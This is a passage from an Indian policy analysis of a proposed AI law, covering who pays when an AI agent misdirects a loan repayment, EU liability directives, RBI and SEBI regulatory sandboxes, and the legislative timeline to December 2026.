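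The lender can still try to recover its costs from the developer under their contract. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) notes that software licences and service agreements govern such relationships, and that disputes over predictive AI usually concern accuracy, liability and performance.

#### The same loss under each option

The table is based on the assumptions that a new law would cover the whole ₹32,500 and that deployers would pay without proof of carelessness. Parliament would have to decide whether to require that proof.

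| Option | Who pays | What Farida must prove | Effect on the lender | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended safe harbour for both companies | Neither, if both met the conditions | That a company failed a condition, and that she has a claim under other law | Does the required checks and little more | The same |
| Negligence | Whichever company was careless, or both | Carelessness, her loss and the link between them | Takes reasonable care, if it expects customers to sue | The same |
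| Strict liability for both companies | Either one, which can then claim a share from the other | That the system misdirected her payment and caused the loss | Prevents errors that cost less to prevent than to compensate | The same |
| Deployer responsibility | The lender | That the lender's system misdirected her payment and caused the loss | Tests the agent and bargains with the developer | Depends on its contract with the lender |

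Safe harbour is a poor fit for this mistake. Prompt removal limits the damage from a defamatory post, but it comes too late once a bank has used a missed payment to set an interest rate. Farida would still have her contract claim against the lender if the exemption covered only the developer, but if it also covered the lender, she could end up paying for an error she could not have prevented.

Under a negligence rule, Farida would have to prove that the lender was careless. The lender might show that it tested the agent on 100,000 payments and found one error. A judge could reasonably call that careful, and Farida would then get nothing. If the lender had skipped a basic comparison of names and loan numbers, she would have a good case, but she would need its logs and probably a technical expert to prove it. If the expert's report cost ₹1 lakh (₹100,000), it would not be worth commissioning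 for a dispute over ₹32,500.

Under strict liability or deployer responsibility, the borrower would not have to examine how the agent worked. Her bank record would show the payment, and the lender's statement would show that it never reached her loan account. If she had typed the wrong loan number, the law should let the lender raise her error as a defence.

Liability would be less clear if the agent had rejected her payment as suspected fraud. Banks are supposed to stop suspicious payments, and they will inevitably block some honest customers. If lenders had to pay for every mistaken rejection, they might let more fraud through. A sensible rule could require the lender to cancel the late fee and correct her credit record automatically, but pay for further losses only if it ignored her complaint or had set its fraud filter unreasonably.

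#### When a contract limits what the developer pays

Holding the deployer responsible works well for Farida because she knows who her lender is. But it may do little to improve the model, because the developer may pay only a small share of the compensation. Suppose the same flaw causes the same loss to 200 borrowers. The lender owes them ₹65 lakh (₹6.5 million), but its contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees, ₹4 lakh, so the lender absorbs the other ₹61 lakh.

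The developer could have fixed the flaw for ₹10 lakh. If this lender is the only affected client, the developer saves money by paying the ₹4 lakh instead, unless it fears losing the client. With three such clients it would owe ₹12 lakh, so the fix would cost less. A large lender might negotiate a higher limit, but a small one will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms.

Parliament could deal with this by making the deployer pay the customer first and then letting it recover a fair share from the developer, whatever their contract says. This seems the best available arrangement for payments. Farida would get her money from the company that holds her records, and the two businesses, which understand the system, would argue about the model between themselves. A developer that runs the service itself, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, would still be responsible because it is also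 the deployer.

One weakness is that the deployer may have no money. If a three-person lending startup fails after its agent's mistake, Farida's claim against it is worthless. Compulsory insurance for risky uses would help, as would letting victims claim directly from the developer when the deployer cannot pay.

### The European Union's two liability measures

The EU tried to make negligence easier to prove. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's breach of duty caused the system's harmful output. Farida would still have had to show that the lender was careless, but she could have used its logs to do so and might not have had to trace every step between its mistake and her loss. The Commission announced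 in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year.

The EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and applies strict liability if the product is defective. It also covers the makers of components, such as a model inside someone else's device. A patient whose AI-controlled insulin pump gave the wrong dose would not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. She would normally have to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but a court could presume the defect or the link if technical complexity made proof excessively difficult.

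The revised directive would not help Farida. It covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of some personal data, but not purely financial loss or damage to a shopkeeper's reputation. India could close an obvious gap in the Consumer Protection Act by copying the directive's definition of a product, but it would still need separate rules for chatbots' false statements and agents' payment errors.

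### Cost and open models

Companies object that wider liability would make AI more expensive and slow its development. Outlook Business' *What is safe harbour and why is India rethinking it* predicts that companies will spend more on monitoring, risk assessment and documentation, and that excessive restrictions could discourage experiments. Manish Mohta, who runs an Indian education technology company, told the outlet that liability should be "proportionate and shared among all involved parties". Insurance would raise costs further, and insurers have little past data for pricing the risk of an AI agent's mistakes.

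Open models, which anyone may download and run, are a harder case. A developer that publishes one cannot see who uses it, add a safeguard to copies people already have, or charge users enough to cover claims. Strict liability for every later harm could deter an Indian university from publishing a model. It could also hurt the government's IndiaAI Mission, which supports 20 proposals for Indian models, according to AskFuzz.

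People who favour liability reply that the losses exist whether or not companies pay for them. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, draws on American experience to argue that chatbot makers should be held responsible for the harm they cause. In the payment case, if the lender has 500,000 borrowers, compensating all 200 victims would cost ₹13 per borrower, once. Without compensation, each victim loses ₹32,500, nearly three monthly instalments. Clear liability could also help companies find customers, including some of the farmers who are reportedly reluctant to use AI.

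The EU's revised directive offers a reasonable compromise on open models. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product remains liable for defects. Under a similar Indian rule, the lender that chose to put the university's model in charge of Farida's payments would have to compensate her in full, and the university would not be liable for publishing it.

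A fraudster who downloads a model and clones a voice on his own computer is the deployer, but the victim may never find him or recover any money. Strict liability would make the model's developer pay for crimes it could not detect. A negligence rule would be fairer because the developer would be liable only if it had failed to take reasonable precautions before release, such as testing how readily the model imitates real people. Those precautions have to come before release because nobody can recall a model once it is public.

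## How would regulatory sandboxes work?

The RBI and SEBI already let companies test new products on real customers in regulatory sandboxes. By April 2025 the RBI had taken 20 products through testing, while by the end of 2024 SEBI had approved only one of 13 applications. MeitY reportedly wants sandboxes for high-impact AI in finance and public services. The RBI's scheme is a good starting point for finance, but it would be harder to copy in public services, where people can't easily refuse to take part and no single regulator is in charge.

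### From application to exit

The RBI's *Enabling Framework for Regulatory Sandbox* (2021) sets out how companies apply to test a product. Suppose a small company wants to test an AI assistant that helps market traders apply for loans in Marathi. It must be registered in India, have a net worth of at least ₹10 lakh (1 million rupees) and show that the assistant is ready for use, because the RBI doesn't provide data or computers for testing. If the RBI rejects the application, the company must wait six months before applying again with a similar product.

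RBI staff then agree the limits of the test with the company. These can include the dates, the type and number of customers, the size of transactions and a cap on customers' losses. If 500 traders took part and none could lose more than ₹10,000, their combined losses could not exceed ₹50 lakh (5 million rupees). The company would use a similar calculation to decide how much liability insurance to buy. The policy must last until three months after the company leaves the sandbox.

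The RBI may relax some rules during the test, such as those on liquidity, board composition, management experience, financial soundness and track record. These all concern the company rather than the product. The RBI does not relax rules on privacy, payment security or identity checks. The company might therefore be allowed to run the test with inexperienced directors, but it would still have to protect the traders' data.

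The RBI also cannot waive an Act of Parliament. If the new AI law required human approval for every large payment by an agent, the RBI could not test a looser rule unless the law allowed it to. MeitY would therefore need to decide which duties regulators may relax and give them that power in the bill.

Before the test starts, each trader must receive a clear explanation of the risks and the available compensation, and give explicit consent, preferably in a local language. Traders must also be able to withdraw. The company reports to the RBI on an agreed schedule and remains liable to its customers throughout.

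The 2021 framework allowed up to 16 weeks of live testing within a process of about seven months. The RBI's *Enabling Framework for Regulatory Sandbox* (2024) extended the process to nine months and required participants to comply with the DPDP Act. At the end, the RBI decides whether the product is viable and acceptable. It can extend a test that needs more time, or stop one early if the product isn't working, the company breaks the conditions or the company's negligence harms customers.

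A company that completes its sandbox test successfully must still meet all its obligations to the customers who took part. Its regulatory relaxations expire, and it may need further approvals before it can sell the product more widely.

SEBI's test has two stages. According to the rules reproduced by TaxGuru, SEBI first approves a small group of users, who must confirm that they understand the risks, and then a larger group. Nasscom notes that to reach the second stage, a company must summarise users' feedback, highlight complaints and explain what it did about them. The applicant must already be registered with SEBI, so an unregistered startup needs a registered partner, which takes sole responsibility for the test.

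### What the RBI and SEBI schemes have produced

The RBI has usually grouped applicants into themed rounds. The table gives the results from the RBI's *Regulatory Sandbox* (April 2025).

| Round | Applications | Chosen for testing | Successfully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail payments | 32 | 6 | 6 |
| Cross-border payments | 27 | 8 | 4 |
| Lending to small businesses | 22 | 8 | 5 |
| Preventing financial fraud | 9 | 6 | 3 |
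| Any theme | 22 | 5 | Still testing |
| Later applications on closed themes | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 123 | 36 | 20 |

The RBI chose 29% of applicants. Excluding the round still under way, 20 of the 31 chosen products (65%) had successfully completed testing, so admission does not guarantee approval. RBI's *Press Releases* shows that a platform through which lenders finance small suppliers also left the any-theme round in August 2025. The RBI said banks and other regulated firms could consider adopting it if they followed the usual rules.

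These figures don't show how many products reached the wider market. They also leave out how many customers took part, how many complained and how much money they lost, which MeitY would most need to know to judge whether the scheme is safe.

SEBI's record is much thinner. SEBI's *Regulatory Sandbox* (2024) lists every application since September 2020. SEBI approved one and rejected six, and applicants withdrew another six. The approved plan was to train and support new mutual fund distributors, which has little to do with AI. Streak AI Technologies and the broker Zerodha withdrew a proposal for limited algorithmic trading by small investors, and SEBI rejected one that involved automated investment advice. The list doesn't include reasons, so it is hard to tell whether the proposals were weak or the conditions too strict.

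MeitY should therefore be careful about treating SEBI's scheme as a proven model. The scheme's rules look sensible, but one approval in more than four years provides almost no evidence of how they work in practice.

### The AI sandbox that the RBI's committee recommended

The *FREE-AI Committee Report* (August 2025), from an RBI-appointed committee on the Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of AI, proposes a different kind of sandbox. Its "AI Innovation Sandbox" would give banks, financial technology companies and their suppliers shared computing power, AI models and good data. A small bank could use it to train a fraud detector and test it before any customer depends on it.

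This sandbox would not involve live customers or relax any rules. It would complement the existing one, whose 2021 framework already listed AI among the technologies companies could test. A fraud detector that failed in the shared laboratory would harm nobody, and one that did well could move to a live test.

The committee thought the RBI could set up the laboratory within a year, with computing support from MeitY and the IndiaAI Mission. It also suggested a fund of ₹5,000 crore (50 billion rupees) for shared infrastructure and innovation, plus ₹1,000 crore a year for five years. The computing support looks feasible, since the mission has made more than 38,000 specialised chips available at subsidised rates, according to IMA India, a business research firm.

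But the new sandbox doesn't seem to have opened. RBI governor Sanjay Malhotra did not mention it in *Winning in the AI Era* (Malhotra, 2026), a speech he gave on 11 August 2026, almost exactly a year after the report, though he reaffirmed the RBI's commitment to its existing regulatory sandbox. He was addressing a conference of bankers about AI, where a launch would have been an obvious thing to announce. He did refer to the RBI's guidelines on managing the risks of models, which were still a draft.

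Two of the committee's other recommendations could matter more to most banks than a sandbox, because the RBI's sandbox has tested about six products a year. The committee wanted regulators to lower compliance requirements for AI that brings poorer people into the financial system, for example through loans below ₹1 lakh (100,000 rupees). It also wanted supervisors to be lenient about a bank's first AI failure if the bank had reported it, commissioned independent audits and tried to make the system fail before launch. The bank would still have to compensate its customers in full.

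### What the new law might add

In April 2026, EnterpriseAM's *India draws up a unified AI regulatory framework* listed testing sandboxes among the planned elements of an AI law, citing Business Standard and its unnamed sources. The July report added the plan to consult the RBI and SEBI, but MeitY has not published a design for the sandboxes.

Business Standard also reported that the government may set a general risk framework for companies launching new AI services. According to AskFuzz's summary, the framework would contain "dos and don'ts" and establish the sandbox in which companies "should" develop these services. The proposal is modest if "should" makes the sandbox optional, but if it makes the sandbox mandatory, every new AI service would need a regulator's attention before launch, much as MeitY's short-lived advisory of March 2024 would have required.

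A compulsory sandbox would probably fail for lack of capacity. The RBI, an experienced regulator, chose only 36 products in almost six years. A general scheme could receive more applications than that in a week. A voluntary sandbox, or one limited to a short list of dangerous uses, would be much easier to run.

The best argument for a voluntary scheme is that companies don't know what the law expects of them. Several firms told IMA India that they were delaying AI projects because they couldn't estimate their legal exposure, even though no rule prohibited what they wanted to do. A sandbox test would let them ask a regulator directly. This would be most useful outside banking and healthcare. IMA India found that companies in other sectors generally have to write their own standards.

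Several regulators may need to cooperate on one test. India's main financial regulators have had a joint procedure since 2022 for products that more than one of them regulates. The telecoms regulator, TRAI (2024), has recommended a separate telecoms sandbox that would cover AI-powered communication tools. A company whose voice assistant made payments over the phone might then have to apply twice, unless the new law set common conditions.

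### Why public services are harder

The RBI's safeguards depend heavily on consent. A trader who dislikes the AI loan assistant can leave the test and apply at a branch. But a widow seeking a pension can apply only to the government, and she may fear that refusing to take part will delay her money, so her signature would be weak evidence that she agreed freely.

Compensation is also a weaker safeguard, since a later payment can't make up for a month without food. And the test may harm people who never joined it. If an AI system sends ambulances to the wrong district, patients elsewhere will wait longer without knowing an experiment caused the delay.

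No single body supervises public services the way the RBI supervises banks. The department that runs a pension scheme knows the scheme best, but it may have chosen the software and want the test to succeed. The AI Safety Institute could give technical help, but it has a small budget and no power over state governments. A workable law would probably name an independent body for each test and let that body restore benefits or stop the software without the department's permission.

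One good design would first test the AI without letting it affect anyone. Suppose a district receives 10,000 pension applications. Officials could decide them as usual while the software assessed the same files separately. If the software would have rejected 300 people whom the officials approved, reviewers could examine those cases to see which decision was right. This would reveal some mistakes without anyone losing a pension because of the software.

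This design can't show how officials would behave once they saw the software's recommendations. In Telangana, officials accepted a mistaken computer match without checking it. A further stage would therefore have to show officials the recommendations, starting in a few offices, while the government kept paying anyone the software flagged for removal.

### Do sandboxes work?

The best evidence comes from Britain, where the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first widely copied sandbox in 2016. Its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) counted 146 applications in the first two rounds. The FCA accepted 50, and 41 of those went on to testing. About 90% of the firms that completed testing in the first round were continuing towards a wider launch. This result is encouraging, but the FCA was assessing its own scheme and had chosen firms that already looked promising.

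Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues addressed this selection problem more carefully in *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (2020), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements. They compared firms that entered the British sandbox early with firms that entered later, and separately with similar firms that never entered. After entering, firms raised about 15% more capital than firms that had not entered, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. They concluded that the sandbox gave investors better information about the firms and reduced the cost or uncertainty of regulation.

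The result is good evidence that a sandbox helps firms raise money. It doesn't show that their products were safer, because the researchers measured funding, not customers' losses or complaints. Investors might value the FCA's attention even if the test didn't protect customers.

A small test can also miss serious problems. If 500 traders use the loan assistant and none suffers a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still plausibly be as high as 0.6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range), or about 6,000 errors among a million customers. If a test with 10,000 people also found no serious errors, that figure would fall to about 300, but the test would expose 20 times as many people to the risk.

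A sandbox is better at finding common problems, such as traders misunderstanding the interest rate, than rare ones. Some harms also appear only after the test ends. For example, a borrower may miss her first repayment months after the RBI has approved the assistant that recommended her loan. Regulators should therefore enlarge a test gradually, as SEBI's two stages allow, and keep monitoring the product after launch.

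### The European Union's duty to provide sandboxes

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires each member state to have at least one national AI sandbox in operation, or to share one with other countries. The EU amended the Act this year to move the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027, so India has little experience from the EU to draw on yet.

The EU's scheme covers AI in general, including high-risk uses such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits. Small companies can normally take part for free. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith will not face administrative fines under the Act, but it remains liable for damage to other people. It can also ask for a report of what it did in the sandbox to help show later that its product complies.

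This would suit an Indian AI law better than copying the RBI's relaxations. A hospital software company gains little from an exemption from board composition rules, but it would benefit from knowing it won't be fined for an honest mistake during a supervised test.

The EU also lets companies test some high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. Participants must generally give informed consent, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The second condition would be particularly useful for tests in Indian welfare programmes, because it protects people even when their consent is doubtful.

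### Chosen firms and unwilling test subjects

Critics argue that sandboxes favour the firms a regulator chooses. The British funding results partly support this objection, since rivals that the FCA rejected presumably missed the same boost. RBI's *Draft Enabling Framework for Regulatory Sandbox* anticipated legal trouble from competitors left out of the sandbox. The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, criticised that draft for setting entry conditions that small startups would struggle to meet and for limiting the scheme to narrow themes.

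The RBI has since dealt with part of this criticism. It lowered the entry threshold, as BloombergQuint's *RBI Lowers Threshold For Companies To Participate In Regulatory Sandbox* reported, and now accepts applications on any theme at any time. But it still has wide discretion over whom to admit. Anantam IAS suggests publishing each sandbox's objectives, exemptions, overall results and exit decisions. Regulators should also publish their reasons for rejecting applicants, with trade secrets removed. If a test shows that a rule is unnecessary, the regulator should relax it for everyone, including the tested company's rivals.

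The other main criticism is that sandboxes experiment on the public. Consent, limits on losses, insurance and a right to withdraw address this concern fairly well for a loan assistant tested on 500 informed volunteers. They don't protect people outside the test, such as a shopkeeper whose payments are blocked by an experimental fraud filter. They also don't ensure that the risks fall fairly, because a company that offers volunteers a discount will mostly attract people who need the money. Anantam IAS recommends that vulnerable people not bear a disproportionate share of the risk, and a regulator could check this by comparing the volunteers with the product's expected customers.

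Without a sandbox, though, companies may launch the same product to everyone. If the law already allows a bank to offer an AI adviser to ten million customers, a supervised trial with 500 is safer. The objection is much stronger when the sandbox permits something that would otherwise be illegal, or when the government is testing software on people who depend on it. A law could therefore require more evidence before a test that relaxes a rule, and forbid any test in which a person could lose food, income or medical care because of a software decision that no one reviewed.

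## How far has the law got, and what steps remain?

The proposed AI law is still at an early stage. As of 6 December 2026, MeitY had published neither a draft bill nor the consultation paper that Vaishnaw had promised for early November. A bill will need approval from the Cabinet, both houses of Parliament and the President, and much of the detail will probably come later, in rules. India's data protection law took five years to go from first draft to Act, and its last provisions take effect only in May 2027. In the meantime, the government can amend the rules under existing laws, which is quicker but reaches fewer companies.

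### From August to December 2026

Officials seem to have said little publicly about the law in August and September. Parliament's monsoon session ran into mid-August, but the online safety bills that Nadkarni describes all came from individual MPs. She wrote at the time that the law's form, scope and relationship with existing statutes "remain to be seen".

Vaishnaw returned to the subject on 8 October, at the Indian launch of a World Bank report on AI. He said he would ask his department for a "regulation-focused consultation paper", to appear within a month, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). A consultation paper describes a problem and possible responses, and asks the public to comment. Vaishnaw said safety was the most important subject. He called deepfakes a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society"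 and said people found them increasingly hard to recognise. The paper would also cover cybersecurity, "psychological disorders" and training people in new skills.

His list overlaps little with the July report. Both include deepfakes, and his statement that industry must take "the primary responsibility" for AI's risks has some bearing on liability. But news reports of the speech mention no consent rule, no limits on AI agents and no sandboxes. He added psychological disorders, by which he may have meant the harm that chatbots can do to vulnerable users, though the reports don't explain. A short speech can't list everything, so the July proposals may well still be in the paper, but no official has confirmed this on the record.

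Vaishnaw also repeated his call for a "techno-legal solution" that combines law and technology, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). UPI's spending limits already work this way, because the payment system blocks any payment above the cap. The approach is harder to apply to deepfakes because, even if Parliament requires platforms to detect them, the detectors may be unreliable.

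On 8 October, Vaishnaw said the consultation paper would "form the basis for the regulations on AI" (Aryan, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*), which could have meant new rules under existing law. He was clearer on 23 October, when he told the NDTV World Summit in New Delhi that AI's risks had crossed a "threshold" that called for a law (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*). He did not say why the government had changed its mind. He named banking, manufacturing, services, finance and insurance as industries adopting AI rapidly, EconoTimes reports, but he proposed no duties for them. He also wanted human oversight of AI systems and how people use them, and asked the leading AI countries to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology.

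By then he was promising the paper in the "coming weeks". The original deadline passed on 8 November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times reported that the paper was late and that MeitY had cited developments in advanced AI models as a reason.

The newspaper noted that the delay came amid worldwide concern over AI and encryption. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), released on 5 December, announced that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. It came too late to explain why MeitY missed its November deadline, but it may have given the ministry a reason to wait longer.

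MeitY's explanation is partly reasonable. If the paper left out what the newest models can do, the public would spend weeks commenting on outdated proposals. But AI models will keep improving, and a consultation paper isn't legally binding, so MeitY could publish one now and add a supplement later. Waiting for the technology to settle will leave companies guessing for longer about what the law will require.

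Such delays are common. A government committee on AI and copyright completed its first working paper in December 2025 and said a second would follow in two months. The second was still unwritten in October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

### Who is shaping the text

Three groups in or close to the government are involved. MeitY's cyber laws division has the most direct role and is reportedly reviewing the IT Act for gaps. It knows the existing system well, but that could limit its thinking, because the IT Rules regulate intermediaries, while the hardest questions about AI concern developers and deployers.

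The AI Governance and Economic Group, which Vaishnaw chairs, brings ministries together. It will probably be most useful for settling disputes between them. For example, the finance ministry may want banks to follow only the RBI's rules on AI agents, while MeitY wants one rule for every company.

A Technology and Policy Expert Committee advises the group. Because it includes industry bodies but apparently no consumer organisation, companies can comment on a draft privately before most of the public sees it. An open consultation would partly correct this imbalance if MeitY publishes the responses. In 2022 the ministry said it would not disclose the comments on a draft data protection bill, so outsiders could not see who had asked for which changes.

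Krishnan, the ministry's secretary, oversees the drafting. In an interview published three days before the July report, he said India needed a "well-calibrated set of rules" that set safeguards for AI platforms without stifling innovation, according to IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). He was studying the US and EU approaches, and pointed out that the United States had been the loudest opponent of AI regulation but now regulated access to some of the most advanced models. His remark suggests he expects less foreign pressure against an Indian law than there would have been a few years ago.

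### From consultation paper to binding law

Several of the usual steps in making an Indian law are only customary, so the government can skip them. The table shows the steps in their normal order.

| Step | What happens | Is it required? |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation paper | MeitY describes the problem and asks for views | No |
| Draft bill | MeitY settles the policy, and the law ministry helps put it into legal language | Yes |
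| Public comment on the draft | People usually have at least 30 days to respond | No, but a 2014 government policy calls for it |
| Cabinet approval | Senior ministers agree to introduce the bill | Yes, under the government's own rules of business |
| Study by a parliamentary committee | MPs hear witnesses and propose changes | No |
| Votes in both houses | The Lok Sabha and the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, pass the same text | Yes, under the Constitution |
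| President's assent | The bill becomes an Act | Yes, under the Constitution |
| Commencement | The Act takes effect, all at once or in phases | Yes; it happens on assent unless the Act provides otherwise |
| Rules | The government fills in details | Only where the Act leaves details to rules, as most do |

The 2014 policy asks ministries to publish a draft law, or at least its main elements, with an explanation of why they need it and how it would affect people's rights and livelihoods. But the policy is not a statute. A ministry that considers consultation impractical or undesirable can skip it and record its reasons for the Cabinet.

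A bill has no legal force when the cabinet approves it, though headlines often say it has been "cleared", or when only one house has passed it. If the two houses disagree, the President can call a joint sitting to vote on it. The President can also return most bills once for reconsideration, but must assent if Parliament passes the bill again. A bill still pending in the Lok Sabha lapses when that house's term ends, no later than mid-2029.

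Even after the President assents to a bill, its rules may not apply immediately. If Parliament passed an AI Act that required consent for synthetic voices "from such date as the government may notify", nobody would have to obtain consent until the government chose that date.

The parliamentary stage can be very short. Hindustan Times' *Parliament sees growing trend of bills introduced, passed in same session* (2026) reports that more bills now pass in the same session the government introduces them. MeitY's bill on online gaming, which banned games played for money, reached the Lok Sabha on 20 August 2025. Both houses had passed it by the next day, and the President assented on 22 August. MeitY had not published a draft for comment.

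If the AI bill moved that quickly, MPs would have little time to examine its definitions, so the best chance to change the wording would come before the bill reached Parliament. The consultation paper therefore matters to a startup worried about the meaning of "developer", or a mimic worried about "imitation", even though the government could legislate without one.

In June 2026, Business Standard's Hindi edition reported that a bill might reach Parliament before the end of the year. That now looks very unlikely, because even if MeitY had published a draft on 6 December, 30 days of public comment would have lasted until 5 January.

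The budget session, which normally begins in late January, would also be too early if MeitY consults properly. The ministry would have to publish the paper, read the responses, write a bill, invite comments on the bill and take it to the Cabinet by about April. The monsoon session in July 2027 looks like the earliest realistic opportunity for a bill with two rounds of comment. The government could go faster by dropping one or both rounds.

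The government could also use an ordinance, a temporary law that the President makes on the Cabinet's advice when Parliament isn't sitting. An ordinance has the force of an Act, but it expires six weeks after Parliament meets again unless Parliament replaces it. No official is reported to have suggested one for AI, and it would be hard to justify after a year in which the ministry missed its deadline for a discussion paper.

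### What happened with data protection

The DPDP Act is the closest precedent, because MeitY prepared it and it also imposed new duties on companies across the economy. The table gives the main dates.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | An expert committee under B.N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge, publishes a first draft |
| December 2019 | The government introduces a revised bill, and Parliament sends it to a joint committee |
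| December 2021 | The committee reports, with 81 proposed amendments |
| August 2022 | The government withdraws the bill |
| November 2022 | MeitY publishes a new, shorter draft for comment |
| August 2023 | Both houses pass a revised version, and the President assents |
| January 2025 | MeitY publishes draft rules |
| November 2025 | MeitY publishes the final rules, and the first provisions take effect |
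| November 2026 | Date set for the second phase, on services that manage people's consent for them |
| May 2027 | Date set for the last phase, which contains most companies' main duties |

The whole process will have taken eight years and ten months. Voting took little of that time, since both houses of Parliament passed the 2023 bill within a week of its introduction. The first bill spent two years with the joint committee, partly during the pandemic, and then the government abandoned it. The second attempt went from public draft to Act in nine months, but companies then waited 27 months for the final rules and got up to 18 more months to comply.

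If MeitY published a draft AI bill in March 2027 and matched the pace of that second attempt, Parliament would pass it in about December 2027. If the rules and phases then took as long as they did for data protection, the last duties would begin in September 2031. These dates are illustrative, but they show that protections could take years to begin even if Parliament voted early. A family that lost its ration card because of a faulty AI system in 2028 might have a new legal right that it could not yet use.

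The delay after August 2023 was mostly avoidable. MeitY could prepare the main AI rules in time to publish them with the bill. MPs voting on a consent requirement would then know whether it meant a ticked box or a signed contract. Parliament could also put the simplest duties in the Act itself and start them on a fixed date. One example is a ban on cancelling someone's benefits without human review, which needs fewer details than a system for licensing voices.

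Companies need time to prepare. Ten days was too short for the February labelling rules, and a bank that has to redesign an AI agent may reasonably ask for a year. But the bank cannot start until it has seen the final rules, so publishing them late harms companies as well as the public.

The years of debate had some value, because a rushed first version might have needed early amendment. But the Act was still controversial and kept its broad exemptions for government bodies, so extra time improves a law only if the ministry uses it to answer criticism.

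### The Digital India Act

The Digital India Act is a more discouraging precedent. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister, presented plans for it in March 2023. It was meant to replace the IT Act and, according to Carnegie India (2024), would also have covered high-risk AI. MeitY held meetings about the plans, but more than three years later it has not published a draft bill.

Worryingly, both the AI law and the Digital India Act began with ministers' speeches and a list of subjects, and neither has a public text. The AI law should be easier to finish because it is narrower. The Digital India Act was meant to cover much of the internet, from online safety to competition, so a dispute over any one part could hold up the rest. But Vaishnaw's October list for the AI law is already getting broader too. If the bill has to cover deepfakes, cybersecurity, mental health and skills as well as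 agents and liability, it could be held up in the same way.

A smaller bill would have a better chance of passing. MeitY could, for example, discuss worker training in the paper but leave it out of the bill, because training requires money and teachers more than new legal duties.

MeitY will also need to decide how the AI law would fit with the Digital India Act if the government revives that proposal. Otherwise, the two statutes could define a high-risk AI system differently, or one could replace the IT Act's safe harbour while the other still relied on it. The simplest solution would be to make the AI law the main statute on AI and leave AI out of the Digital India Act.

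### What the government can do meanwhile

Amending the IT Rules is the government's quickest option. MeitY went from its first draft on synthetic media to binding rules in about four months. It must place such rules before Parliament, which can change or cancel them, but they apply in the meantime.

Rule changes can also stall. MeitY closed comments on its March and April 2026 proposals on 7 May, according to AZB & Partners, and seven months later they still seem to be drafts. The ministry could adopt them without waiting for the AI law.

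MeitY could also try to add a limited consent rule, which might require platforms to remove a labelled AI advert when the person imitated complains that they never agreed to it. That would help both the singer with the cloned voice and the schoolteacher who can't afford a lawsuit, but it could not give either of them a right to compensation.

Financial regulators have more freedom in their own sectors. The RBI can decide how AI agents prove that a customer has authorised a payment, and SEBI can tighten the duties it already places on firms that use AI. Neither regulator can help someone harmed by a hospital's chatbot or a welfare department's software.

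The government could set requirements for AI in public services through its contracts. Vaishnaw said on 8 October that it would create a panel of approved companies and startups that could bid for departments' AI projects. According to Aryan, the panel will cover both central and state departments. The reports don't give the conditions for joining, but the government could require all suppliers to keep logs, test whether their software confuses people with similar names, and prevent it from cancelling a benefit without an official's decision.

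These conditions could take effect with the next tender, years before an AI Act. They would not cover software that a department builds itself or that a state buys elsewhere. A citizen harmed by covered software would also find it hard to enforce a contract between a department and its supplier. But the department could, without a vote in Parliament, refuse to pay a company that ignored the conditions or remove it from the panel.
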